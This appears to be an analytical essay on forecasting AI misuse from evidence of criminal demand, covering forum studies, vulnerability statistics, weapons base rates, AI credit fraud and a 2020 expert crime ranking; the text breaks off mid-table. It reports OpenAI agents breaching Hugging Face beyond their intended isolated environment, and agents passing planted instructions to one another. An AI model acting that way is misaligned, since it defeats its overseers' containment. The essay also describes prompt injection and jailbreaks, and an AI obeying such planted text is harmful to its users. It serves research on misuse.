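Before 2022, students, fraudsters and people who wanted fake nudes left plenty of evidence of what they were after. Existing demand is a poorer guide to hacking, mass-casualty weapons and attacks on AI systems. Criminals had bought stolen access for years, but forecasters could not tell from those purchases when AI would change hacking. Very few groups have ever sought mass-casualty weapons, so forecasters have little demand to observe. In mid-2022 nobody was trying to manipulate AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, because the public did not yet have them.

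### Talk and use on criminal forums

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) reports that Genesis Market, which police seized in 2023, had sold about 1.5 million stolen digital identities that helped buyers take over other people's accounts. Offenders could also buy or copy ready-made attack tools. A forecaster in mid-2022 might reasonably have concluded that criminals badly wanted access but would not gain much more of it if code became easier to get.

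Forum evidence supported that conclusion for three years. Hughes and colleagues collected 97,895 AI-related threads started between November 2022 and December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. Members were excited about "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as free of safety restrictions, but most posts asked for free access or speculated about the future. The apparent makers of one such chatbot withdrew it and admitted it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new software flaw. From late 2024, ways around mainstream chatbots' safeguards usually stopped working within a week.

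The study covers forums that anyone can join, so it could have missed closed groups and people who succeeded and kept quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that a method that worked would normally lead to guides and tools for sale, as earlier methods did. That is a good argument about ordinary offenders, who make money by selling to one another, but it is much weaker for a government or a small professional group with no reason to sell.

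Sundriyal and colleagues reached a similar result on Dread, a dark-web forum. They searched for 32 AI-related expressions in 373,024 posts and comments from nine fraud-related communities, dated February 2018 to January 2026. Mentions rose about twentyfold after ChatGPT's release but made up only 0.30% of the total. The hacking community accounted for 62% of the mentions. The communities devoted to banks and money laundering together had eight mentions in almost 18,000 posts and comments, and the first in the laundering community came 27 months after ChatGPT's release.

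Laundering posts also drew more replies than posts in any other part of the forum, which the researchers attribute to the complexity of cashing out. AI was almost absent from these discussions, even though offenders seem to need a lot of help with this step. However, the search only counted mentions of AI, so it would have missed a launderer who used a chatbot every day without mentioning it.

Use picked up in 2026. Hughes and colleagues extended their collection to July and found that many members had begun using Anthropic's model Claude for coding, mostly for ordinary programming. Many then announced a finished project and complained that they couldn't make money from it, so writing software was not what limited them.

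### The surge in recorded flaws

Security researchers list publicly known software flaws in a shared catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

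Even forecasters with up-to-date counts underestimated the number of vulnerabilities catalogued in 2026. FIRST (2026), an international association of security response teams, gave a median forecast of 59,427 new CVEs for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports a higher forecast in its title. Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026) reports that by late September experts expected 96,000. The CVE catalogue passed that figure with seven weeks of the year left. Greig gives 10,740 new entries for August. At that rate, 2026 would end with about 117,000, near the top of FIRST's interval.

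Some of the increase occurred because VulnCheck and the code-hosting site GitHub expanded their cataloguing and added old records, according to Help Net Security. But Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to people using AI to search for flaws.

Most of those people do not seem to be criminals. KIberblick credits the surge to many researchers and companies that scan code with AI tools. Anthropic's programme, Glasswing, accounts for only 442 entries, about 0.5% of the year's total. A forecaster who looked for AI's first big effect on hacking in criminal forums would have missed it. Nothing in forum posts from late 2025 pointed to the surge that came within months, and evidence from 2022 could hardly have been more useful.

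### What an exploited share of 1.4% implies

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), VulnCheck's half-yearly analysis, explains the 1.4%. VulnCheck counted 495 flaws for which it found the first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, then divided by the number of flaws published in the same six months. Some of the 495 were older, so the ratio does not show what share of this year's flaws attackers will eventually use. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* comes closer to that share, reporting that attackers exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025 during that year.

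Applying the ratio to VulnCheck's November total gives

0.014 × 100,222 ≈ 1,400

exploited flaws. VulnCheck had added 884 to its list in all of 2025, according to Hackread's *The Deadly 1%* (2026), so 1,400 would be a rise of almost 60% with several weeks still to go. A small, steady percentage sounds reassuring, but when the total doubles and the share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. The rise here would be smaller than that only because the share was higher in 2025. It stood at 1.9% in the first half of that year, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026).

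The figure of 1,400 is probably too high. VulnCheck had counted 495 newly exploited flaws by the end of June, about 82 a month, and would have had to find about 200 a month after that to reach 1,400. KIberblick reports that the share was still about 1.4% in November, but it may have been repeating the half-year figure. At the pace of the first half, the whole year would bring about 990 exploited flaws, only 12% more than in 2025.

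Other counts also show exploitation growing more slowly than publication. Cisco's security research unit, Talos, found that published flaws rose 105% in a year while additions to the American government's list of exploited flaws rose 37% (Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google's researchers counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited from January to August, against 127 in all of 2025. That is equivalent to an increase of about 67% over a full year, which is faster than the 37% but from a much smaller count.

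A demand-based forecast can explain the gap. If attackers used only about 1% of the flaws published in 2025, they already had far more than they needed, like the password thieves who had more stolen credentials than they could cash out. More flaws do little for them. Garrity reports that attackers had exploited only 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to find, about the same share as for flaws in general.

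Google's researchers think attackers may find AI more useful for turning a newly published flaw into an attack than for discovering unknown ones. After an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software, one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its publication, and five more groups were within a week. VulnCheck's median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The security company Recorded Future gives an average of 24 hours, down from 72 (Carrier Management, 2026), but that can't refer to the same set of flaws.

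Faster attacks matter because defenders have slowed down. According to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), organisations took a median of 43 days to fix a flaw, up from 32, and attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of data breaches. However, Garrity found that the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication had stayed at roughly 200, as in 2024 and 2025. Counts of flaws also leave out the number of victims, so a flaw used against one company counts as much as one used against thousands.

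OpenAI disclosed that its autonomous agents had breached another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. Carrier Management reports that OpenAI had meant the agents to stay inside an isolated test environment, and that the breach took hours where a human would probably have needed weeks. Nobody could have predicted the breach from records of what hackers want to buy, because no criminal had wanted it.

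### How often groups have sought mass-casualty weapons

Only a few well-known groups have tried to use chemical or biological weapons against crowds or cities. In 1972 two young men in Chicago founded a group called RISE and planned to spread disease. In the 1980s an American extremist group, the Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord, stockpiled poison for an attack on a city's water. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Al-Qaeda pursued biological weapons around 2000, and Islamic State used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria in the 2010s.

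That makes five groups in the fifty years to 2022, or about one a decade. The list excludes governments, poisonings aimed at particular people and undiscovered plots. The count also depends on the criteria for inclusion. In 1984 followers of the guru Rajneesh made more than 700 people in Oregon ill by contaminating restaurant food, but they seem to have wanted to keep voters at home rather than kill them.

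Five cases are too few for a precise rate. If such groups appear at random and at a constant average rate, five in fifty years is compatible with anything from about 0.3 to 2.3 a decade. No group on the list has killed thousands of people with these weapons, but that is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of such an attack is p each year, the chance of seeing none in fifty years is (1 − p)^50, which stays above 5% as long as p is below about 6%. Fifty years without such an attack therefore can't rule out an annual risk of several percent.

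Forecasters would also struggle to notice a change. If AI raised the number of groups from one a decade to three, they would need many years to tell the increase from chance. By contrast, the FBI receives hundreds of thousands of scam complaints a year, so a tripling would be obvious.

The few cases suggest that these groups were held back more by a lack of ability than a lack of desire. Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years to prepare. Its biological weapons failed, and its subway attack killed fewer than twenty people, though it injured many more. Aum's demand went unmet because it lacked skill. If AI supplied that skill, past failures would be a poor guide to the next attempt.

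People who already have the skill to carry out an attack may leave no trace of demand for help. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army laboratory. He would already have had what he needed at work, so he would have had no reason to ask for it on a forum.

### Judging the risk by capability

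The expected harm from such weapons in a year is roughly

n × s × h

where n is the number of attempts, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm if it does. Evidence of demand is mostly evidence about n. Suppose there is one attempt every ten years and a success would kill 100,000 people, an invented figure. If AI raised the chance of success from 1% to 3%, expected deaths would rise from 100 to 300 a year without anyone new wanting a weapon. Tests of what AI systems can do bear on s, so here they reveal something that evidence of demand can't.

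Anderljung and Hazell (2023) argue in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that restricting AI capabilities is justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and there are targeted ways to intervene. Most frauds and fakes leave time for other measures. Platforms can remove a fake, banks can sometimes reverse a payment and courts can punish the offender. Punishment after a mass killing comes too late, and the threat of it is unlikely to deter an attacker who expects to die.

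Their main reservation is that a restriction can reduce legitimate use more than misuse. Their example is OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. A filter on biology questions could similarly obstruct far more students and researchers than terrorists. But missing a real danger could kill thousands of people, which is far worse than delaying research and perhaps losing some discoveries.

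A model's high score on a test of weapons knowledge can exaggerate the danger. Anderljung and Hazell point out that the ability to design a toxin causes harm only if someone can also produce and distribute it, and that many export controls on chemical weapons restrict the ingredients rather than the knowledge. A forecaster should therefore ask which step stops people from carrying out an attack. If it is getting materials and handling them safely, a model that explains the theory well adds less risk than its score would lead one to expect.

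The best argument against forecasting misuse from capability alone is that attempts are rare. Many scientists have had dangerous knowledge for decades, and hardly any have used it to kill. But that argument weakens as more people gain the ability. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million would attempt an attack if able to. The expected number of attackers would be 0.01 among 100,000 specialists, but 10 among 100 million users of an AI system that gave them the same ability.

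### Instructions planted for AI agents

An AI agent reads web pages, emails and documents as it works. Anyone who can put text where the agent will read it can plant instructions there, hoping the agent will treat them as its user's. Security researchers call this prompt injection. There was nothing to measure in mid-2022, because hardly anyone had an agent that could read their email or spend their money.

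Hughes and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a much older attack in which a database mistakes what a visitor types for a command. A forecaster who knew about SQL injection could have predicted that some AI systems would confuse information with instructions, but would have found it much harder to predict how much access people would give those systems.

In *70 posts tagged “ai-misuse”*, a collection from his blog, Willison discusses reports that hackers had taken over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot to connect them to a new email address. Willison thinks this barely qualifies as a planted instruction, because Meta had given the bot the power to hand over accounts. That access made the attack trivial. People were already trading social media accounts, and the bot gave thieves a new way to steal them.

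Willison also quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on a danger that involves no thief. AI agents isolated in separate test environments discovered that they could leave instructions for one another in a shared store of software, and these instructions changed what the other agents did. Green argues that personal agents connected by email or shared documents could spread hostile instructions in the same way, like a computer worm. This is a possibility, and the tests are evidence only that the mechanism works.

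The closest thing to a market for planted text grew out of search engine manipulation. Hughes and colleagues found forum members trying to make chatbots recommend their brands by spreading mentions of them on sites such as Reddit. One member said he owned over 30% of the sources a chatbot used in his niche, though he had gained no visitors from it yet. These people still wanted customers, and they applied their old methods to chatbots because customers now looked there. A forecaster could have predicted this from the market for search rankings.

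### Fraud around free AI credits

Many AI companies give new customers free credits for tokens, the small units of text by which companies bill for the use of a model. Fraudsters open large numbers of accounts to collect the credits, then use or resell them. *Free tokens for sale*, by the login software company Okta, attributes the demand to the cost of AI and restrictions on who can use it. Sellers charge a fraction of the official price, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*.

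*Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft is wreaking havoc* (Roberts, 2026) reports that token thieves accounted for one in six new sign-ups and that abuse of free trials had more than doubled in six months. Information Age's *Canva cracks down on AI credit fraud* cites a Stripe estimate of 7.4% for abuse of free accounts. The lower figure may cover a narrower kind of fraud, since some thieves run up bills they never pay. Stripe, a payments company, sells a product that detects this fraud, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem.

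The rate at individual companies can be much higher. After one Stripe client blocked fraudulent accounts, the share of sign-ups that became paying customers rose from 1 in 25 to 1 in 3. If the blocked accounts would never have paid and the number of real customers stayed the same, then (1/25) / (1/3), or 12%, of the original sign-ups were genuine and 88% were fake. Claire Vo, who runs a product-planning tool called ChatPRD, found that one group was using repeated free trials to build maps for the video games Roblox and Fortnite with her AI agent, and she decided to end free trials altogether.

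Other thieves take over paying customers' accounts. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who received a $25,000 bill and an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone stopped the fraud.

### Was theft of computing time a close enough precedent?

The demand for free computing time existed long before ChatGPT. Criminals were already breaking into other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, which turns computing time into money. In 2021 GitLab and Docker, which provide tools for programmers, both restricted free computing services because people were using them for mining. A forecaster in mid-2022 could have reasoned that any company giving computing time to strangers would attract fake accounts, and that AI companies would need a great deal of computing time.

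The two crimes sometimes happen in the same break-in. Garrity describes attackers who exploited LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications. They collected login details, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, and installed software to mine cryptocurrency. An attacker who controls a machine can sell its computing time as AI access or as cryptocurrency.

Hughes and colleagues found that forum discussion of reselling OpenAI credits increased within months of ChatGPT's release. Members also traded chatbot accounts and asked for help evading bans, as they had done with social media accounts. By 2026 some sellers were defrauding other members by advertising access to Claude that they did not have.

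But the precedent of mining cryptocurrency on stolen machines gives little idea of the scale of AI credit fraud. A stolen machine earns a miner only what the cryptocurrency is worth, whereas AI credits are useful to millions of people who have no interest in crime and would like a cheaper chatbot. An estimate based on mining profits would have missed those buyers. The long-standing trade in shared and stolen subscriptions to paid services would have been better evidence.

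It is also easy to pick the right precedent in hindsight. Comparing planted instructions to SQL injection suggests that criminals should already be attacking company chatbots in large numbers, but Hughes and colleagues found little forum discussion of such attacks beyond news reports. They think this may be partly because most companies have not yet managed to hand whole tasks to agents, and they expect criminal markets to appear when companies do.

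## The 2020 expert ranking of AI crimes, checked against events

The best test of forecasting from demand is a list of misuses drawn up before the results were known. *AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues, 2020), from University College London, contains such a list. It ranges from fake video calls to small robots that climb in through letterboxes and open the door to a burglar. The paper gives the number of crimes as 18 but describes 20. *AI enabled future crime* (Greatrix, 2020), a summary for the Police Foundation, also counts 20.

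### How the workshop ranked the crimes

The researchers began by collecting examples from academic papers, news reports, fiction and popular culture. In February 2019 they held a two-day workshop with 31 people, of whom 14 came from universities, 10 from government, police and defence, and 7 from companies. The delegates worked in small mixed groups and rated the crimes on four scales:

- harm to victims or to society
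- criminal profit, meaning how far the offender gets what he wants, whether that is money, terror or somebody's ruined reputation
- achievability, meaning how feasible the crime is with available technology
- defeatability, which despite its name is higher for crimes that are harder to stop

Each group arranged the crimes on a grid with few spaces at the extremes and more in the middle, so it had to decide which ones stood out. The researchers averaged the groups' ratings, adjusted the four scales to the same average and spread, and combined them into one score:

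min(achievability + defeatability, harm + profit)

The first sum represents how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second represents how much damage it does. The score is the smaller of the two, so a crime ranks high only if both sums are high.

Criminal profit is partly a measure of demand, because people are drawn to crimes that give them what they want. But it measures what one successful offender gains, not how many offenders there are. Terrorists, for example, may value an attack very highly, but there are few of them. Profit can also have no effect on a crime's score under the formula. Suppose a crime scores 1 for profit, 0 for harm, −1 for achievability and 0 for defeatability. The two sums are −1 and 1, so its score is −1, and doubling the profit score would not change that.

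The researchers sorted the results into three groups:

- **High:** audio and video impersonation, driverless vehicles as weapons, tailored phishing, disrupting AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail, AI-authored fake news
- **Medium:** misuse of military robots, "snake oil" (fraudulent products sold as AI), data poisoning, learning-based cyberattacks, autonomous attack drones, denying people access to online services, tricking face recognition, manipulating financial markets
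- **Low:** exploiting biases in algorithms (such as gaming search rankings), burglar bots, evading AI detection, fake reviews, AI-assisted stalking, forging art or music

Impersonation ranked first overall and forgery last. The delegates were looking up to 15 years ahead, so only about half of that period had passed by 2026.

### The missing crime

The list of 20 crimes does not include making fake sexual images. The closest entry is impersonation, but its examples are a fake child asking elderly parents for money, a fake voice asking for access to a secure system, and fake videos of public figures behaving badly. The blackmail entry mentions "sextortion", used there to mean scammers falsely claiming to have hacked a victim's camera. Pornography comes up as something criminals might hide from automated detection.

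The delegates had evidence of demand for fake sexual images. Reddit had banned its face-swapping forum the year before, and CFake had been collecting fake nudes of celebrities since 2007. Anyone who started by asking what people were making with deepfakes would have put sexual images on the list.

Caldwell and colleagues offer a likely explanation, which is that delegates tended to rate severe harm to one person below lesser harm to many. The researchers call stalking extremely damaging, but it got a low harm rating because they saw no way for it to operate at scale. They were thinking of how many victims one offender could reach. A fake nude usually harms one person, but a free tool lets a huge number of people each make one, as later happened with nudify apps.

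### What the 2018 and 2020 reports expected

Two other well-known forecasts came out around the same time. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) drew on a 2017 Oxford workshop and considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years. They reasoned mainly from the properties of AI systems. Attackers usually have to choose between many crude attacks and a few good ones, and AI should weaken that tradeoff by doing skilled work cheaply. Their main example was phishing tailored to each victim. They also expected cloned voices, automated hacking, drone attacks and fake videos of politicians.

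The scenarios were meant as illustrations, so it would be unfair to mark them down for events that haven't happened, such as a cleaning robot assassinating a finance minister. One scenario, in which chatbots win people's trust through long conversations and perhaps eventually pose as someone else on a video call, was very close to how scam compounds now use AI.

They also cite a survey at a security conference in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within a year. A single attack would have proved those respondents right, so the survey was a poor forecast of how common such attacks would be. Eight years later, ordinary offenders on the forums described in the previous section still made little use of AI.

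Brundage and colleagues knew about the face-swapped adult videos on Reddit but presented them mainly as an early sign that people would stop trusting video. They thought the websites' crackdown had probably slowed the technique's spread.

The second forecast is *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2020 by the security company Trend Micro, the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI and the European Union's police agency Europol (UNICRI, 2020). It had much better evidence of demand than the workshop did. *Malicious Uses* cites Deeptrace's count of deepfake videos and concludes that people still used the technology overwhelmingly for pornography made without consent. It then sets that use aside and suggests that criminals had done so little else with deepfakes because people quickly flag fakes, good ones took skill, and older criminal methods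 were cheaper and worked better.

The last of these reasons is an argument from demand, and it held up well for low-skilled hackers, who already had ready-made scripts. But when the authors describe seven future uses of deepfakes, they leave out fake sexual images of adults, the main use they had just described. The seven are disinformation, stock market fraud, extortion, sexual crimes against children, faked evidence, malware aimed at deepfake hobbyists, and a market for deepfake services.

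Trend Micro's *Exploiting AI* also found a good deal of demand on criminal forums. It describes a bot that imitated human listeners on Spotify to inflate a song's play count, a discussion of bots that would create fake Instagram accounts, and a tool for analysing 1.4 billion leaked passwords and logins. The first two are ways of gaming a platform's algorithms, which the London workshop had put in its low group.

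### What incident databases count

Checking such a forecast requires a record of how people later used AI. The AI Incident Database collects incidents from news reports and public submissions, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that clusters news articles. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged these two with a third database and found 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. Of these, 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor, which lists about 19,349 entries. Much of the difference is because the OECD also lists hazards, or dangers that had not yet hurt anyone, and because the merged count removes duplicates.

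Counting these entries over time can be very misleading. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three things, which can be written as

recorded incidents = use of AI × harm per use × share of harm that gets reported

Suppose use doubles, harm per use halves and the press reports twice as large a share of cases. Recorded harm doubles, but actual harm stays the same. The 50% annual rise in incidents that Booth (2026) reports for 2022 to 2024 could therefore reflect any mixture of changes in use, harm per use and press coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, describes two opposing biases. Public interest in AI produces more reports, while incidents that have become routine get less coverage. The paper suggests that the second effect is probably much larger.

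The database's counts also depend on what its editors search for. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 into themes, including 27 scams, 25 cases of political influence and 12 of sexual imagery. Fourteen of the political cases concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed manipulated videos around an election there and searched the local press for older ones. Without the Kosovo cases, there would be fewer than half as many political cases as scams. Atherton warns readers not to treat the size of each group as a measure of frequency.

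An entry can also represent one victim or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the later entries covered large groups of users. Similarly, Atherton's list has only 12 entries on sexual imagery, compared with 27 on scams, but people made millions of sexualized images with Grok alone.

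Press coverage also does not track the amount stolen. The AI Incident Database has 30 news reports on the theft of $25 million from Arup and only six on a $35 million fraud in which a cloned voice reportedly deceived a bank manager in Hong Kong.

The databases can therefore establish that something happened, but they are a poor guide to how often. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used news reports in this way, examining 191 cases from January 2023 to March 2024. It found that most cases involved manipulating someone's likeness or faking evidence, using easily available tools and little skill. Most of the attacks on AI systems themselves were demonstrations by researchers.

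### Eleven crimes, scored for demand

The table covers all six crimes in the high group and five of the other 14. The demand and outcome scores were assigned for this comparison, not by the experts. The demand score runs from 0 to 3 and measures how much evidence there was by 2020 that offenders wanted the specific thing AI would do for them. Burglar bots, for example, are scored on evidence that burglars wanted robots, not on how common burglary is. A 3 means the activity was already widespread without AI, a 2 that it was established but smaller or less well documented, a 1 that there were a few cases, and a 0 that there was little or no sign of it.

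The score for outcomes by 2026 is 2 if many offenders use AI for the crime, 1 if there are isolated or limited cases, and 0 if there is no known case. Much of the evidence on demand comes from Caldwell and colleagues, Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol, and many of the recent cases are in Atherton's list.

| Crime | Experts | Demand by 2020 | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio and video impersonation | High | **3:** fraudsters routinely posed as bosses and relatives, and a fake voice cost a British firm nearly £200,000 in 2019 | **2:** common in scams |
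| AI-authored fake news | High | **3:** false stories were abundant, and Russia had run a large campaign in 2016 | **2:** common, though cheap fakes outnumbered AI ones in 2024 |
| Large-scale blackmail | High | **3:** mass emails bluffing about compromising videos were common | **1:** individual cases, some with fake sexual images |
| Tailored phishing | High | **2:** Russian hackers had sent tailored messages to over 10,000 people in the US Defense Department, but most phishing was generic | **1:** works in experiments, with little sign of a general rise in phishing |
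| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | **1:** attackers had driven into crowds in several cities, including Nice and Berlin | **0:** accidents, but no known attack |
| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | High | **0:** demonstrations by researchers, little sign of interest from offenders | **1:** small cases, such as $200,000 in tokens taken from a trading bot |
| Snake oil | Medium | **2:** con men had sold worthless technology to governments | **2:** AI-themed investment scams, one network using 15,500 web domains |
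| Learning-based cyberattacks | Medium | **2:** crude automated attacks were routine, and forum members asked about AI hacking tools | **1:** a few cases, including ransomware run by a language model |
| Exploiting biases in algorithms | Low | **3:** manipulating search rankings was an established business | **2:** one of the schemes in which AI has helped offenders most |
| AI-assisted stalking | Low | **2:** apps for tracking other people were already available | **1:** individual cases, including a man whose stalking ChatGPT allegedly encouraged |
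| Burglar bots | Low | **0:** no sign that burglars wanted them | **0:** no known case |

### Did demand order the crimes better?

The two rankings can be compared by counting the pairs of crimes in which the one ranked higher also had the higher outcome. Eleven crimes make 55 pairs, and the outcomes differ in 38 of them. The demand scores put 29 of these pairs in the right order and 2 in the wrong order, with 7 ties. The experts' groups got 12 right and 11 wrong, with 15 ties, so by this measure the experts did no better than chance.

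That overstates how well demand predicts these crimes. Anyone assigning the scores in 2026 already knows what happened and can easily find a little more evidence of demand for a crime that took off. Another scorer could reasonably give one more point each to tailored phishing, stalking and driverless vehicles. Demand would then get 21 pairs right and 4 wrong, which is still better than the experts but much less impressive. The choice of crimes also favours demand. The five from the lower groups were included because there was something to say about their outcomes, which favours crimes that happened and makes the experts look worse for ranking them low.

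The outcome scores also measure how common a use of AI is, not how much AI has added. People who gamed search rankings in 2020 were always likely to use AI for it later, so using demand as a predictor there meant predicting only that an existing business would continue. The experts may have been right to worry less about such crimes. Caldwell and colleagues argued this about fake reviews, which people already wrote by hand. They expected AI to make the work more efficient while each campaign stayed small, so AI would replace human work without expanding the crime. The scores in the table cannot be used to refute this.

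The experts also ranked how worried people should be, which depends on harm as well as frequency. Driverless vehicles are their clearest miss so far, but their forecast period runs to 2034 and a single attack could kill many people. As with mass-casualty weapons, several years without an attack are weak evidence that the risk was small. It is fairer to criticise them on tailored phishing, which they rated high for profit and achievability, because nobody seems to have asked whether phishers lacked well-written emails.

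Ranking the crimes by demand produced two errors. It placed blackmail above snake oil, and driverless vehicles above attacks on AI-controlled systems. The second error was hard to avoid, because there was almost no demand for attacks on AI agents before such agents existed. The workshop did anticipate attacks on AI systems that handle money, which a forecaster relying only on evidence of demand would have left out.

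Leaving out sexual images was a bigger failure than any mistake in the ranking. On the evidence available in 2020, they would have had a demand score of 3, and their outcome score is clearly 2. Any forecaster would have listed most of the experts' top concerns, but the experts left out the use for which demand was easiest to see.

News coverage probably influenced both the ranking and the record used to check it. During the workshop, the press was covering OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, and the researchers cite one such story as support for rating AI-authored fake news as highly achievable. They acknowledge that current events, including anxiety about elections and disinformation, shaped the discussions. The incident databases draw on the same kind of coverage. A fake video call from a company's finance director makes a good story, so such calls worry experts beforehand and appear often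 in the databases afterwards, which partly explains the experts' success with impersonation. AI probably also writes a great many fake reviews, but these rarely make the news. They would have had a demand score of 3, but they are not in the table because none of Atherton's themes covers them and their outcome is unclear.

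## A procedure for forecasting misuse from demand

Criminologists have long worked on a similar problem, because new consumer goods often bring new kinds of theft. In *Hot Products*, a report for the British Home Office, Clarke (1999) noted that burglars often took televisions and video recorders but rarely microwave ovens, which were about as valuable and as easy to reach. He proposed that thieves prefer goods that are concealable, removable, available, valuable, enjoyable and disposable (easy to sell), or CRAVED for short.

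### What thieves steal and how they sell it

Clarke thinks all six properties help determine which goods thieves choose, but that the amount they steal depends mainly on how easily they can sell the goods. Habitual thieves probably commit a large share of all thefts, and people who live off burglary need to sell what they steal. Cars are valuable and stand unguarded for hours, yet most car thieves are joyriders, because few thieves can store a car or find a buyer for it. Selling is the limiting step in much theft, as cashing out was for the password thieves in the introduction.

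*Tackling Theft with the Market Reduction Approach* (Sutton, Schneider and Hetherington, 2001) draws on interviews with thieves, dealers and buyers. Some inexperienced burglars could not sell what they had taken and gave up after two or three attempts, while those who sold their first haul tended to continue. The interviews also showed that thieves' offers kept the market going more than buyers' requests did. In the 1994 British Crime Survey, 11% of respondents admitted buying stolen goods in the previous five years.

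A forecaster who counted only requests for stolen goods would have missed many of these buyers. Nudify apps pose the same problem, since some users may never have looked for one before they saw an advertisement. Forecasters can find such people with surveys that ask what they would do if someone made them an offer, as Rigby and colleagues did with essays.

Clarke also describes a sequence that the criminologists Ken Pease and Paul Ekblom noticed. A company launches a product with little thought for crime, offenders exploit it, and the company adds protection only after what Pease calls a "crime harvest". The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies gives mobile phones as an example.

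Clarke's figures contained an early sign of that harvest. Between the 1996 and 1998 British Crime Surveys, the share of thefts in which someone lost a mobile phone rose from 1.0% to 2.1%. No other item on his list of 20 doubled. Clarke knew that phones could create their own illegal market, but he picked out televisions, cash and wallets when he discussed trends in the list. Phones had ranked nineteenth in 1996, so anyone who looked at size rather than growth would have ignored them. *Anticipating Mobile Phone 'Smart Wallet' Crime* (Farrell and Whitehead, 2008) reported that police were still struggling with the wave of phone thefts that followed.

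### Seven steps

Together with the record of AI misuse since 2022, these precedents suggest the following procedure.

1. Name the want and who has it. "Deepfakes" is the name of a technology, whereas "a fake nude of someone I know" is a want. A user, a viewer and an offender who needs the fake for blackmail will respond differently when it gets cheaper. The list should start from what people already buy, request and watch, because the 2020 workshop started from crimes that AI might enable and left out sexual images.

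2. Measure the want. The forecaster should use at least two indicators with different weaknesses, record growth as well as size, and count the whole activity, with or without AI.

3. Find the limiting step. It helps to ask what offenders pay most for, wait for or complain about. Sutton and colleagues point out that police routinely ask arrested thieves how they steal but seldom ask in detail how they sell.

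4. Estimate how far AI lowers that step. The cost formula from the introduction, (c0/c1)^e, gives a rough growth factor, and a forecaster should try several values for each input. Companies' decisions also matter. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues that a few models capable of realistic sexual fakes can drive much of the misuse, so a forecast may need one probability for a world in which a company releases such a model and another for a world in which none does.

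5. Check for saturation and substitution. A want that most people have already satisfied has little room to grow, and AI may only replace an older method.

6. Give a probability with a date. The forecast should state a threshold, a deadline and the source that will settle it.

7. Score it later, alongside a forecast that simply extends the existing trend and one that starts from AI capabilities.

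Saturation affects stolen goods and AI-made content differently. Clarke quotes a thief who used to get £70 or £80 for a video recorder and seven years later was lucky to get £20, because shops by then sold new ones for about £70. That left little reason to steal them. Cheap fake nudes also reduce what sellers earn, but they make the abuse easier for everyone else, so a forecaster would be wrong to conclude from collapsing prices that the problem was shrinking.

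Substitution is also easy to overestimate. American criminals used to copy other people's mobile phone numbers onto their own phones, a fraud known as cloning. Better technology had all but eliminated it by December 1999. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, the next most common phone fraud, opening an account under a false name, did not then jump. One possible reason is that organised criminals could mass-produce clones but not false accounts. When an old method and a new one need different skills, a forecaster should not assume that offenders will switch methods and commit as many offences as before.

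People most often skip the sixth step. Farrell and Whitehead warned in 2008 that phones with built-in payment cards would probably attract more thieves and could lead to new kinds of theft and violence. The warning was sensible, but their abstract gives no number or deadline, so we cannot judge whether it was right.

A simple way to mark a probability is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. One score says almost nothing about a forecaster's skill, so the comparison with the rival forecasts has to cover many misuses.

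The procedure should stop at the second step if there is nothing to measure, as with very rare attackers or products that do not exist yet. Forecasters also cannot use it to predict when a better model will arrive.

### Comparing the indicators

| Indicator | What it shows | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
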